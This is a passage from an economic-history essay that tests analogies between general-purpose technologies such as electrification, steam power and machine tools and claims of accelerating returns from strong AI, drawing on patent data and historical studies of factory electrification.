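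Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, more closely match Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's mechanism. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how nineteenth-century American toolmakers solved problems for gun makers and then sold the solutions to makers of sewing machines and bicycles. Each industry that bought tools gave the toolmakers more experience and a larger market, and later customers benefited from both.

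Unlike washing machines and dynamos, machine tools also help to make better versions of themselves. A toolmaker can use an accurate lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate one. This loop made metalworking far more precise, but it did not lead to runaway improvement. One would expect this if the feedback was real but too weak to sustain itself, since people still had to do all the designing.

Patent records since 1920 do not suggest that machine tools had an unusual influence on other inventors. Koutroumpis and colleagues found that other inventors cited patents in mechanical engineering, the group that includes machine tools, about as often as average until around 1970 and less often afterwards. These records start too late to test Rosenberg's account, because the toolmakers he wrote about had done much of their work before 1920.

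Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, is the reverse case. Graham and Iacopetta found that its patents were significantly more "general" than those in information technology, meaning that the later patents citing them were spread more evenly across different fields. However, a citation shows only that another inventor's patent refers to the idea, not that factories use it. Bekar and colleagues think nanotechnology showed the potential to become a general-purpose technology early on, but they warn that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, and nobody has yet made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. On these criteria, wide citation makes nanotechnology a good candidate for a general-purpose technology but does not establish that it is one.

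### Whether the category is too loose

If steel and railways count as general-purpose technologies, it is hard to say which technologies do not. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam and electricity. Other writers have added the water wheel and mass production. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright worried that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

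The economic historian Alexander Field objected in 2011 that a single-purpose invention like the cotton gin can have enormous effects, while a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose but only slightly better than what came before it. If so, being general-purpose is different from being important, and it is unclear why economists should build a theory of growth around general-purpose technologies.

Bekar and colleagues, including two of the economists most closely associated with the broad definition, reply that the theory allows for other inventions to matter as much, so the cotton gin is not a counterexample. They exclude the felt-tipped pen by adding a requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. A writer can use a ballpoint instead, but most modern devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else.

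Cave and colleagues reject the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no substitutes, because nearly every technology has them. In the 1930s, gas and electricity companies competed for British households, and nobody concludes from this that electricity was not general-purpose. The objection holds for cooking and heating, but not for radios and computers, which could not have run on gas. The requirement is hard to apply in advance, because people learn which uses have no substitute only after inventing them.

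The loose boundary is a lesser problem. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each of the three criteria to some degree. Bekar and colleagues agree, and compare this to the distinction between capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries, which is useful even though industries vary continuously between the two. The comparison is a fair defence of fuzzy categories, but it gives historians no way to decide borderline cases. Anyone applying a theory that predicts what happens after a general-purpose technology arrives must be able to tell when one has arrived.

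Nuvolari questions whether even steam fits the models of general-purpose technologies, which assume a single core that improves and spreads. Steam power lasted from Newcomen's engine in the early eighteenth century to the end of the nineteenth, and in that time engineers moved from low-pressure to high-pressure engines, which drew on different knowledge. Engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping then developed their own designs, and an improvement that worked in one industry often failed in another. If steam was one technology, it lasted so long that many other inventions also affected growth over the same period. If it was several, economists need a rule for distinguishing new general-purpose technologies from better versions of old ones, and Nuvolari says they have mostly not produced one.

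Bekar and colleagues respond by defining a general-purpose technology by its links to other technologies, not by its effects on the economy. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared five industrial countries and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread through their factories. Electricity still qualifies under Bekar and colleagues' definition, which does not depend on such findings.

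This defence makes the label less useful for forecasting. If a general-purpose technology is defined partly as one that makes inventions possible in other sectors, then inventions follow its spread by definition. This makes the second premise of the accelerating-returns argument true, but we learn very little from it until somebody measures how many inventions followed and how quickly. The third premise, that AI is such a technology, becomes harder to establish in advance. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990. A forecaster in 1950 could have judged only the computer's potential, which fuel cells also had.

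## Why the early stages are slow, and what the power grid changed

A technology with great potential can have very little effect for decades. There are at least four possible reasons, and they lead to different forecasts, but people who cite the Industrial Revolution tend not to distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation is that steady percentage growth looks flat while the base is small. Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly what a large field produces, and the emperor is only starting to notice. By the last square, the total is 18 million trillion. Kurzweil's other example is the Internet, whose early doublings hardly anyone outside science noticed.

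If this is the whole explanation, nothing special happens at the takeoff, and anyone who measured the percentage growth rate early could have forecast the later growth. However, as Kelly's objection implied, the shape of the curve does not show which square of the chessboard we are on. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing was about halfway across the board, because performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the first programmable computers. But his fitted curve for speed per dollar, which starts in 1900, gives about 48 doublings by 2000, well into the second half.

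Missing complements can also hold a technology back, and they cause the slow first phase in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model. If missing complements are the cause, adoption should be uneven. Gains should appear early where the complements already exist, and people building from scratch should adopt before people with old equipment.

With some technologies, the value of joining depends on how many others have joined. Suppose a power company must spend $1,000 to run a line down a street and $20 to connect each house, and each household will pay $100. With ten customers, the company would spend $1,200 and collect $1,000, so it doesn't build the line. With thirteen, it would spend $1,260 and collect $1,300. Small differences in demand can decide whether a street gets electricity at all. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* compares such thresholds to the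 spread of a virus. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, 100 cases lead to about 900 more and the outbreak ends. If each infects 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings almost 12,000 new cases, provided enough people remain to infect. Adoption should come in clusters, and a technology just below its threshold may stay there forever.

Finally, some things do not work at all until every component does. A light bulb is useless in a house without current, whereas an electric motor saves a little coal even when it drives an old-fashioned shaft. Suppose a machine needs all ten of its parts to work. If each part works half the time, the machine works about once in a thousand attempts. At 70 percent per part, it still works less than 3 percent of the time, but at 99 percent it works nine times in ten. Success should therefore come suddenly, with little warning for people who watch only the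 finished machine.

### Electrification

Writers on this subject most often cite the electrification of the United States. Thomas Edison invented his lamp in 1879 and opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but most motors had less than one horsepower until 1885. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when they estimate that electricity supplied 1 percent of the horsepower in the median industry. They also date the opening of the Niagara Falls hydroelectric station to 1894, while Devine dates it to 1895. Machines with their own motors and centralised grids spread widely only after 1915. By 1929 nearly 70 percent of homes had electricity.

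Multiplying Devine's totals for factory power by the electric share shows how much electric drive manufacturers had.

| Year | All factory drive (million horsepower) | Electric share | Electric drive (million horsepower) | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0.015 | |
| 1899 | 9.9 | just under 5% | 0.5 | about 33-fold |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | about 9-fold |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 3.4-fold |
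| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 2.2-fold |

Percentage growth was fastest in the first decade and fell in every decade after that. The growth looks like a takeoff only in absolute terms, because manufacturers added half a million horsepower in the first decade and 18 million in the last. Electrification looked slow in the 1890s because it started from a small base, but its growth was nothing like the steady doubling on the chessboard. Someone in 1899 who expected another half million horsepower by 1909 would have forecast about a fifth of the true figure, and expecting another 33-fold increase would have given more than three times the true figure.

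### From one shaft to many motors

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned a main metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected it to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

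The earliest electrified factories kept this system of shafts and only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This made sense where cheap water power was some distance away, because wires could bring it to the mill. But for large plants that already had efficient steam engines, steam was usually cheaper. Wengenroth (1993) similarly argues in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that where steam was established, electric drive had to offer something that steam could not easily do. People at first hoped that it would do so by reviving small workshops.

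In the 1890s, engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric had 43 such motors at its works in Schenectady, New York, each turning about 120 feet of shafting. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so even in the best case the saving was less than 1 percent of costs.

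Much larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. With no shafts overhead, they could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor space. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and if one motor failed, only one machine stopped. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures probably overstate the gains, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to report them. But even a tenth of the claimed gain would have been worth more than the saving in coal.

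To get these benefits, a manufacturer had to rearrange his factory, and often build a new one, as well as buy motors. He also needed different machine tools, because in 1901 toolmakers generally still built theirs to run from belts. The engineer F. B. Duncan complained in 1904 that there would be no permanent advance until the motor and the tool were designed for each other. A 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction.

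Unit drive also required much more motor capacity. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small. Separate motors must each handle their own machine's heaviest load, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times as large. The table above exaggerates the growth of the 1920s, because factories that changed from group drive to unit drive added horsepower just to run the same machines.

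Some engineers wanted a motor on every tool, known as unit drive, as early as 1895, so the delay was not due to a lack of imagination. Unit drive did not become the usual method until after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. One shoe factory in Maine kept its long shafts until 1962.

### Why owners waited

David used this history to argue that the weak productivity figures of the computer age were not so strange. In 1899, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and it took roughly two more decades for electricity to reach half of homes and supply half of factory power. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) writes that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

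*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restates his explanation. Electricity from utilities was expensive until its real price fell sharply between 1914 and 1917. More importantly, the old factories still worked, and it did not pay to replace them. Unit drive also cost more to install, by 10 to 27 percent in a 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, not counting the savings on a building designed for it.

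Factory owners could sensibly wait to electrify. Suppose a steam factory makes goods for $80 each. A new electric factory could make them for $65, but building it adds $20 to the cost of each, for a total of $85, so the owner of the steam factory does better to keep it. A newcomer without a factory has to build one either way. If a new steam factory would also add $20, her goods would cost $100 each with steam and $85 with electricity, so she builds the electric one. Electrification is then delayed until old factories wear out or demand grows enough for firms to build new ones.

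The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Devine found that utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with firms that already generated their own power, and unit drive spread quickly during the investment boom of the 1920s. David and Wright found that countries that started later caught up fast. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used proportionally about as much electric power as American ones. By 1930 Japan's transition was more complete than America's. Many small Japanese workshops had never mechanised, so they could start with small electric motors. But latecomers could also copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out, which would have sped up their transition even if old factories had never been an obstacle.

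David did not claim that computers would repeat all this. He thought the analogy illuminating but said it would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

### The contribution of the grid

Factories were already electrifying before they relied mainly on the grid, which then greatly extended the change. In 1909, electric motors provided a quarter of all factory drive, and 64 percent of their capacity ran on power that manufacturers generated themselves. Utilities therefore powered only about 9 percent of all factory drive. By 1919, 57 percent of motor capacity ran on purchased power, which comes to about 30 percent of all factory drive. The grid thus accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase in electric drive's share during the decade when electricity overtook steam.

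Alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances, so utilities could replace many small stations with a few large ones. Steam turbines, the main engines in power stations by about 1917, made large stations cheaper to run per unit of power. Political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and connect their systems across whole regions.

Large stations needed many customers, and joining the grid became more worthwhile as others joined. Edison's company had realised in the 1880s that factories would use power by day and lamps at night. The same generators could serve both, so each kind of customer made the other cheaper to supply. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free. Many small manufacturers could not afford a power plant and had rented space in buildings where a turning shaft supplied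 power, but now they could buy electricity instead.

Homes depended on the grid more than factories did, since few families could run their own generator. Jovanovic and Rousseau blame the slow start on the cost of wiring, the difficulty of reaching rural areas and the lack of affordable appliances before about 1915. Missing complements and the need for more customers are hard to separate here, because a family has little reason to connect without appliances such as an electric iron or washing machine, and companies have little reason to develop them until many families have connected.

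Electrification is a poor example of a system in which nothing works until the last component does. Edison went from the lamp to a working power station in three years, and manufacturers could electrify in stages, some of which paid for themselves.

### Steam engines and horses

Steam took longer, for different reasons. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Roots of Progress (2024) imagines an observer at the time predicting that engines would power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The prediction would have been right, but engines took more than fifty years to come into wide use in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine.

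Much of the delay came from the engine itself. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but could not turn a grindstone. Early on, the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water back upstream to flow over a water wheel again. The engine also burned so much fuel that it paid only where fuel was cheap, as at a coal mine. James Watt's engine was far more efficient and could turn machinery smoothly, but it was still too heavy for a locomotive, which needed high-pressure steam.

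Missing complements explain less of steam's delay than of electricity's. Devine points out that American manufacturers who switched from water power to steam did not have to redesign their factories, because they kept the same system of shafts and belts. If redesign were the usual cause of delay, steam should have spread through factories sooner after its invention than electricity did, but it took longer. Steam engines had to become good enough for each use separately, so even steady improvement could open up one use and then no other for decades.

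Railways also increased the demand for horses at first, because people still had to get goods from the station to farms and houses. The American agricultural census of 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase" in horses. Steam never replaced horses on most farms, because the engines were so heavy that they damaged the soil. Tractors with internal combustion engines replaced them in the twentieth century. Someone who expected engines to replace farm horses would eventually have been right, unless they had expected steam ploughs to do it.

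### Slow starters that stayed marginal

Electricity and steam both started slowly and later transformed the economy. People tell these two stories because the technologies succeeded, so the stories don't show that a technology that is slow today will do the same.

A slow start is compatible with a later takeoff, but it is not evidence for one if failed technologies start slowly at least as often as successful ones. Suppose inventors develop 100 promising technologies, 10 of which eventually transform the economy, and 9 of those 10 start slowly. A historian who studies only the 10 will correctly report that transformative technologies nearly always start slowly. But if 81 of the 90 failures also start slowly, only 9 of the 90 slow starters succeed. That is 10 percent, the same chance that any of the 100 had before anyone knew how it would start. If all 90 failures start slowly, the figure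 drops to about 9 percent, and a slow start is slight evidence against success.

The failures are easy to forget. Robert Stirling patented a hot-air engine in 1816, and it never became more than a specialist machine. Fuel cells are still a marginal technology, though William Grove demonstrated the principle around 1839. Even Second Thoughts, which argues that AI could transform the world within fifty years, grants that predictions of total change are usually wrong.

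A proponent can make a stronger case by explaining why a technology is slow. An engineer who recommended unit drive in 1901 did not have to rely on its slow start, because he could point to factories that already reported large gains and say what the others lacked. Early success is good evidence only if it comes in conditions that other people can afford to copy. American engineers used fuel cells successfully in spacecraft in the 1960s, where cost hardly mattered, and this was a poor guide to their prospects in cars.

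### AI before 2012

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections. Its five best guesses included the correct label for about 85 percent of the pictures, compared with 74 percent for the runner-up. Much of the rapid progress since then grew out of this method, so the decades before 2012 are the natural candidate for AI's slow early stage.

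Electrification is an imperfect analogy for those decades. Useful electric motors existed by the late 1880s, and most of the delay was in getting factories to use them well. AI researchers before 2012 were still trying to make the core technology work, so they were more like the engine builders between Newcomen and Watt.

Missing complements plausibly explain much of the delay. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to train networks with several layers, but they had slow computers and few labelled examples. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards designed for video games. Neural networks were already reading handwritten numbers on cheques in the 1990s, a narrow task for which researchers could collect enough examples. We would expect this kind of early, patchy success if the method worked but its complements were missing.

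Growth from a small base explains the slow early stages of computing better than those of AI. Computer speed per dollar grew roughly exponentially throughout, but nobody had a comparable unit for intelligence, and AI research went through slumps in the 1970s and late 1980s when funders lost patience. Second Thoughts compares the field at intervals of twenty-five years. In 1950 computers could not play a decent game of checkers, and by 2000 one had beaten the world chess champion. That is great progress, but comparisons so far apart cannot show whether it was steady.

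The number of other users mattered to AI mainly indirectly, through markets and networks that had grown up for other purposes. One laboratory's neural network did not become much more useful because another laboratory had one. But people who played video games paid for the development of graphics cards, and Internet users posted the photographs that researchers later labelled.

It is harder to say whether AI was waiting for a last component. The 2012 result depended on having the method, the data and the computing power together, but earlier networks with less data and slower computers had also worked, though badly, so image recognition does not fit the pattern very well. Strong AI might fit it better. An engineer in 1900 could draw the electric factory he wanted and list what he still needed, but nobody in 2012 had such a list for strong AI, so nobody could say how much work remained.

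Some approaches to AI also started slowly and stayed marginal. In 1975, the leading systems included rule-based programs for diagnosing diseases, which, as Second Thoughts notes, never came into real-world use. Few researchers worked on neural networks at the time. Both approaches had started slowly, so a forecaster who took a slow start as a promising sign would have had no reason to prefer neural networks, which later succeeded.

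## Invention during Britain's Industrial Revolution

In Britain, invention sped up before steam power was common. The government granted about seven patents a year until the 1750s and about 500 a year by the 1840s, according to the Economics Observatory, which draws on Sullivan's *England's Age of Invention* (1989). That is growth of nearly 5 percent a year for ninety years. On Sullivan's figures, the rise began after 1750, when steam engines were still used for little except pumping water.

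Nuvolari estimates that steam engines made up about 1 percent of the capital in British mining and manufacturing in 1760 and 3.4 percent in 1800, and that the share was still rising in 1907. Mines, textile mills and metal manufacturers had more than four-fifths of the engines in 1800, so most industries hardly used steam.

Patents are an uneven guide to invention, so a list that does not depend on them is useful. In *General Purpose Technologies and the Industrial Revolution*, Dudley (2010) compiled such a list, with 116 important inventions made in Europe and America between 1700 and 1849. He included an invention if at least two of four historians of technology mentioned it, and used the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to decide when only one did. The table shows the 77 British inventions alongside steam's share of capital.

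| Period | Important British inventions | Per million people at the start of the period | Steam's share of mining and manufacturing capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1749 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2% (in 1760) |
| 1750–1799 | 34 | 2.2 | 3.4% (in 1800) |
| 1800–1849 | 33 | 1.3 | 7.2% (in 1830) |

The number of important inventions more than tripled while steam was still rare. It then stayed level as steam's share doubled, and fell relative to population. The spread of steam therefore cannot have started the rise. Steam may have helped to sustain invention later, since patents continued to increase after 1800. Historians tend to remember the first machine of a kind better than later improvements to it, so Dudley's list could miss many small later inventions.

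Inventors do not seem to have responded much to steam power before it spread, although they sometimes respond early to a technology they expect to spread. Nuvolari reports that most of the famous textile machines were designed for older sources of power, and that early mechanisation came before steam. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine of 1769, for example, is still known as the water frame.

A defender of the analogy could argue that the spread of machinery in general, rather than steam power, caused the rise in invention. This argument is close to circular for the eighteenth century, because new machines were a large part of the invention it is meant to explain. It is much stronger for the nineteenth century, when machine making had become an industry of its own.

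### What patents measure

A British patent was expensive and slow to get. Applicants had to go through several offices, as the Economics Observatory explains, and needed separate patents for Scotland and Ireland. Many inventors went without patents. Benjamin Huntsman, whose crucible steel is on Dudley's list, tried to keep his process secret, and Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule.

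Inventors also could not always learn much from other people's patents. The economist Julius Koschnick describes the obstacles in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026). Until 1734, applicants did not have to describe their inventions in writing. After that, they filed descriptions at any of three offices, where readers could find one only if they knew the inventor's name, and nobody checked whether the inventions worked.

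In 1852 Parliament created a single Patent Office and cut the initial cost of protection across the United Kingdom from more than £300 to £25, with further fees to keep a patent beyond three years and again beyond seven. Grants rose almost at once from about 500 a year to about 2,000, though inventiveness had surely not quadrupled. Because steam was spreading quickly in the same decades, anyone who treated the patent count as a count of inventions would find a surge in invention just when the analogy predicts one.

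The earlier acceleration had no such simple cause. Parliament did not cut patent fees in the 1750s, and the patent law dated from 1624, when England came close to abolishing its patents altogether (MacLeod, 2009, *Patents for invention*). A law more than a century old does not explain why patenting took off when it did, although MacLeod and Nuvolari's *Patents and Industrialisation* quotes the economist Douglass North's view that by 1700 the law had set the stage for the Industrial Revolution. Inventors may still have become more willing to patent as markets grew, which would make the rise in invention look steeper than it was.

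A simple count also gives a steam engine and a new kind of buckle the same weight. In *Bennet Woodcroft and the Value of English Patents, 1617-1841*, Nuvolari and Tartari instead weight each patent by how visible it was in the technical and legal literature of the time. They use an index that Woodcroft, an official at the new Patent Office, compiled in the 1850s. Patents that nobody wrote about add little to the weighted total. Nuvolari and Tartari consider the measure a reasonable proxy for a patent's value, though a patent could also attract attention because its owner filed many lawsuits over it.

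*Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) scored the quality of all English patents from 1700 to 1850. It used the scores to separate macroinventions, which are radical new ideas, from microinventions, which improve on existing ones. The microinventions clustered in time, but the macroinventions did not.

The clusters could have formed because each major invention prompted a series of improvements, or because inventors were busier when trade was good. The result for macroinventions is harder to reconcile with accelerating returns. If each radical idea made the next one easier to find, such ideas should have become more frequent towards 1850.

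### Engines and their neighbours

Dudley tested directly whether steam, coke smelting and mechanised spinning led to further inventions nearby. He counted these three as general-purpose technologies, along with machine tools, the industrial production of soda, continuous-flow milling, looms controlled by punched cards, interchangeable parts and the electric telegraph. He divided the other 107 inventions into 51 by two or more unrelated collaborators and 56 by one person.

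His data cover 201 city regions in three half-centuries, for a total of 603 observations. He asked whether a region that had produced a general-purpose technology in one half-century produced more of the other inventions in the next. Because more than nine-tenths of the observations are zero, he used a zero-inflated Poisson model, which separately estimates the chance that a region could not have produced any inventions and the number to expect from a region that could. He also controlled for city size, the country's population, nearby coal, religion, recent political revolutions and other factors.

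Each earlier general-purpose technology was associated with about 2.8 times as many collaborative inventions (the coefficient is 1.015, and e^1.015 is about 2.8) and about 1.5 times as many inventions overall. It was associated with only about a quarter as many inventions by individuals, but this result is barely significant.

Dudley thinks people near these inventions learned to work with strangers. Thomas Newcomen, a hardware merchant, developed his steam engine with John Calley, a plumber. Each partner in such a venture risked being cheated by the other, and a nearby success would have made the risk look smaller. In his view, the first engine helped later inventors mainly by showing them that a partnership could work.

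A simpler explanation for some of the later inventions is that they were improvements to the first ones. Of the 34 British inventions in the second half of the eighteenth century, 11 were better steam engines or parts for them, and James Watt made 8 of these. Watt's engine business was in Birmingham, close to where Newcomen had built his first engine. However well people cooperated, they could not have made these improvements without an existing engine. These inventions improved a core technology, whereas the analogy with industrial history relies mostly on downstream invention, in which other industries find new uses for the technology.

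The statistical result also rests on very few cases. Only six of the nine general-purpose technologies appeared early enough for the data to cover the following half-century, and Dudley places the first three near Birmingham. His estimate therefore compares a few regions with the rest. Birmingham and London may have kept producing inventions because they had many skilled metalworkers, and might have done so even without the earlier inventions.

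Dudley measured where technologies began, not where people used them, so even a much larger sample would not show whether diffusion causes invention. If a Birmingham engine prompted a Manchester mill owner to invent something, Dudley would have counted the invention as coming from a region with no general-purpose technology of its own.

### Machine tools

The best evidence that widespread machinery can itself lead to invention is Nathan Rosenberg's history of machine tools. Toolmakers carried solutions from gun makers to the makers of sewing machines and bicycles, who also had to cut, drill and grind metal.

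Joseph Brown, of the American firm Brown & Sharpe, designed a milling machine in 1862 to cut the spiral grooves in twist drills. Gun makers needed the drills, and workers had been filing the grooves by hand. Manufacturers of sewing machines and textile machinery then bought Brown's machine for different work. His firm also developed a machine to grind the hardened steel parts of sewing machines, and bicycle and car makers later needed precision grinding too.

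British toolmakers had done something similar earlier, when they adapted a method for making guns to make steam engines at a time when hardly any engines were in use. Watt had struggled for years to get a cylinder round enough to hold steam. John Wilkinson worked out how to bore cannon accurately in 1774, and the next year he built a machine that bored cylinders for Watt's engines.

Workers also carried solutions from one workshop to another. Henry Maudslay helped Joseph Bramah build machines for making locks before setting up his own workshop, where he trained Richard Roberts. Roberts has five entries on Dudley's list: a planing machine, a large lathe, a metal power loom, an automatic spinning mule and a drilling machine. If he had invented only the loom, he would have needed someone else to work out how to make its parts.

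In this account, diffusion matters because a toolmaker can carry a solution from gun makers to sewing-machine makers only if both industries exist and use metal parts. This is the part of industrial history that most resembles the second premise of the argument about strong AI, that inventions multiply once a general-purpose technology is widespread.

But it describes the nineteenth century much better than the eighteenth. Eight of the 33 British inventions on Dudley's list from 1800 to 1849 are machines for shaping, joining or measuring metal, and most of Rosenberg's American cases are later still. Invention had been rising for decades by then, so machine tools can help to explain why it continued, but something else must have started the rise.

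The size of the effect is also unknown. Rosenberg followed solutions that spread from one industry to another, which are the ones historians can trace. To estimate the effect, they would also need to know how many tools only ever worked for the industry that first paid for them.

### Theory and practice

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, which is about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things. Earlier societies had produced major inventions, such as the mechanical clock, but each wave of improvement had soon faded. Mokyr argues that in the eighteenth century, advances in each kind of knowledge began to lead to advances in the other, so improvements kept coming. His explanation does not require machinery to have been widespread first.

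Early theories of moving water were mostly wrong, but they conflicted, which gave engineers specific questions to test. The engineer John Smeaton built working models of water wheels and measured their output. According to Koschnick, traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, while Smeaton's design and other improved wheels captured 60 to 80 percent. The measurements then helped theorists correct their account of how water behaves.

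It is hard to know how typical such stories are. Koschnick looked for the same pattern in about 286,000 printed titles from 1600 to 1800 and in short descriptions of patents. He could use titles because English publishers printed summaries on their title pages, averaging about 55 words. He classed encyclopedias and works on applied physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry as propositional. He classed technical books, patents, and works on navigation and scientific instruments as prescriptive.

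He compared the titles using a language model trained largely on old texts, since a modern one might not capture that "fire engine" often meant a steam engine. He called a title innovative if it resembled the next twenty years of work in its field more than earlier work. A title with an average similarity of 0.6 to later work and 0.5 to earlier work would score 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. He then measured how much each title had borrowed from the other kind of knowledge by checking whether it was more similar to recent work of that kind than its nearest predecessors had been.

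Before 1720, practical works that borrowed more from theory were less innovative than others in the same field and year. Some applied ideas that were sound in theory but useless in practice, such as melting metal with a burning glass. This relationship turned from negative to positive in the 1720s and 1730s and was clearly positive from 1740. In 1760–1779, doubling the borrowing was associated with a 10.6 percent higher innovation score. Theoretical works that borrowed more from practical ones were no more innovative than others until 1740, but by 1760–1779 doubling the borrowing was associated with an 8.3 percent higher score.

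These dates fit Mokyr's explanation far better than the dates of steam's diffusion fit the rival explanation. The two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other at about the time patents began to rise rapidly, or slightly before. For patents alone, borrowing from theory was beneficial only from 1760.

Koschnick tested whether a change in writing style could explain his results. Borrowing from poetry, law and the other subjects outside his two groups did not show the same pattern, except that medicine was a slightly better source for theorists in 1740–1759. The results also largely held when he had an AI model rewrite every title in a plainer style.

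Koschnick's measures are very noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the correlation between his innovation score and later references to the patent is only 0.02. Averages over about 3,000 titles can still reveal a real pattern, but they show only that borrowing and innovation went together, which may be because able authors did more of both. Koschnick also found that fellows of the Royal Society borrowed more across the divide, as did members of the Society of Arts, which promoted useful inventions.

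He also found no significant benefit from theory for patents in textiles, the industry with many of the most famous new machines. The benefit was strongest in fields such as engines, metallurgy, glass and pottery. But Nuvolari cites Gustave Adolphe Hirn, a pioneer of thermodynamics, who said that a full scientific theory of the steam engine had been of little use to engine builders.

Mokyr's feedback loop is nevertheless closer to Kurzweil's accelerating returns than anything in the spread of steam. People used what they learned from one generation of devices to improve the knowledge behind the next. But a loop can be positive in Koschnick's sense and still fade if each round of improvement prompts a smaller one, as can happen between a core technology and its users. Koschnick's figures support Mokyr's date for the change. However, they do not show how many new works each advance led to,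 and his estimates stop in 1779, so whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself remains an open question.

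## Invention after electricity and computers spread

Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated the number of US patents granted per person each year from 1790 to 2002, a period that covers the spread of both electricity and computers. They found two surges, one between 1900 and 1930 and a stronger one after 1977.

The surges roughly match the periods in which they think the two technologies were spreading. They date the electric era from 1894 to about 1929, when adoption levelled off, and the computer era from 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor. Writing in 2005, they saw no sign of the computer era ending. They had expected the surges to match these periods because people should patent more new products while a technology is spreading. They also asked whether the match could be chance, which is possible with only two surges to explain.

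The decades between the surges matter just as much for the argument about strong AI. Americans patented less per head in those decades, although electricity was more widespread than ever. Most factory machinery and most homes already ran on electricity by 1929, and afterwards factories kept using it and more homes joined the grid. If widespread electricity made people more inventive, patents per head should have stayed at least as high as in the 1920s. On these figures, invention rose while electricity was spreading and fell back once it was widespread, which looks like a temporary burst rather than a rate that keeps rising.

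### The quiet decades

War may explain part of the dip. Jovanovic and Rousseau noticed that patenting slowed during the Civil War and the Second World War and picked up after each, and they suggested that inventors wait for a better time to release new products. But waiting out a war delays inventions by only a few years, and the dip lasted for decades. The baby boom after 1945 may explain a little more. Patents per head are calculated using the whole population, including children, so the extra births would have lowered the figure even if every adult had stayed equally inventive.

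Changes in patent law are harder to dismiss. Jovanovic and Rousseau show that legal changes around the world were correlated with the American figures, which may therefore partly reflect how easily inventors could get and enforce a patent. They defend the later surge by citing Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner, who found that the surge of the 1990s was worldwide and had no systematic link to policy changes in particular countries, and concluded that technology was the cause. That evidence does not rule out legal changes as a cause of the 1900–1930 surge.

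Trademarks provide a partial check, since patent law does not govern them. Registrations per head followed much the same pattern as patents, but with a steeper upward trend. However, a firm that copies a rival's soap also needs a trademark, so more trademarks can mean more competition without more invention.

The earlier surge also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020), by the economist Bryan Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, describes patents per head as essentially flat from 1870 to 1930, followed by a dip until 1980 and then a spike. In 1890 the Patent Office granted 25,322 patents for a population of about 63 million, or about 400 per million people. In 1910 it granted 35,168 for a population of about 92 million, or about 380 per million. A surge that began in 1900 must therefore have started from a low point, and at first it only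 brought the rate back toward its earlier level.

So the fall after 1930 looks better supported than the rise before it. If patents per head were about as high in 1890 as in 1910, electricity may not have brought even a temporary burst of invention large enough to show in the total.

### Breakthrough patents

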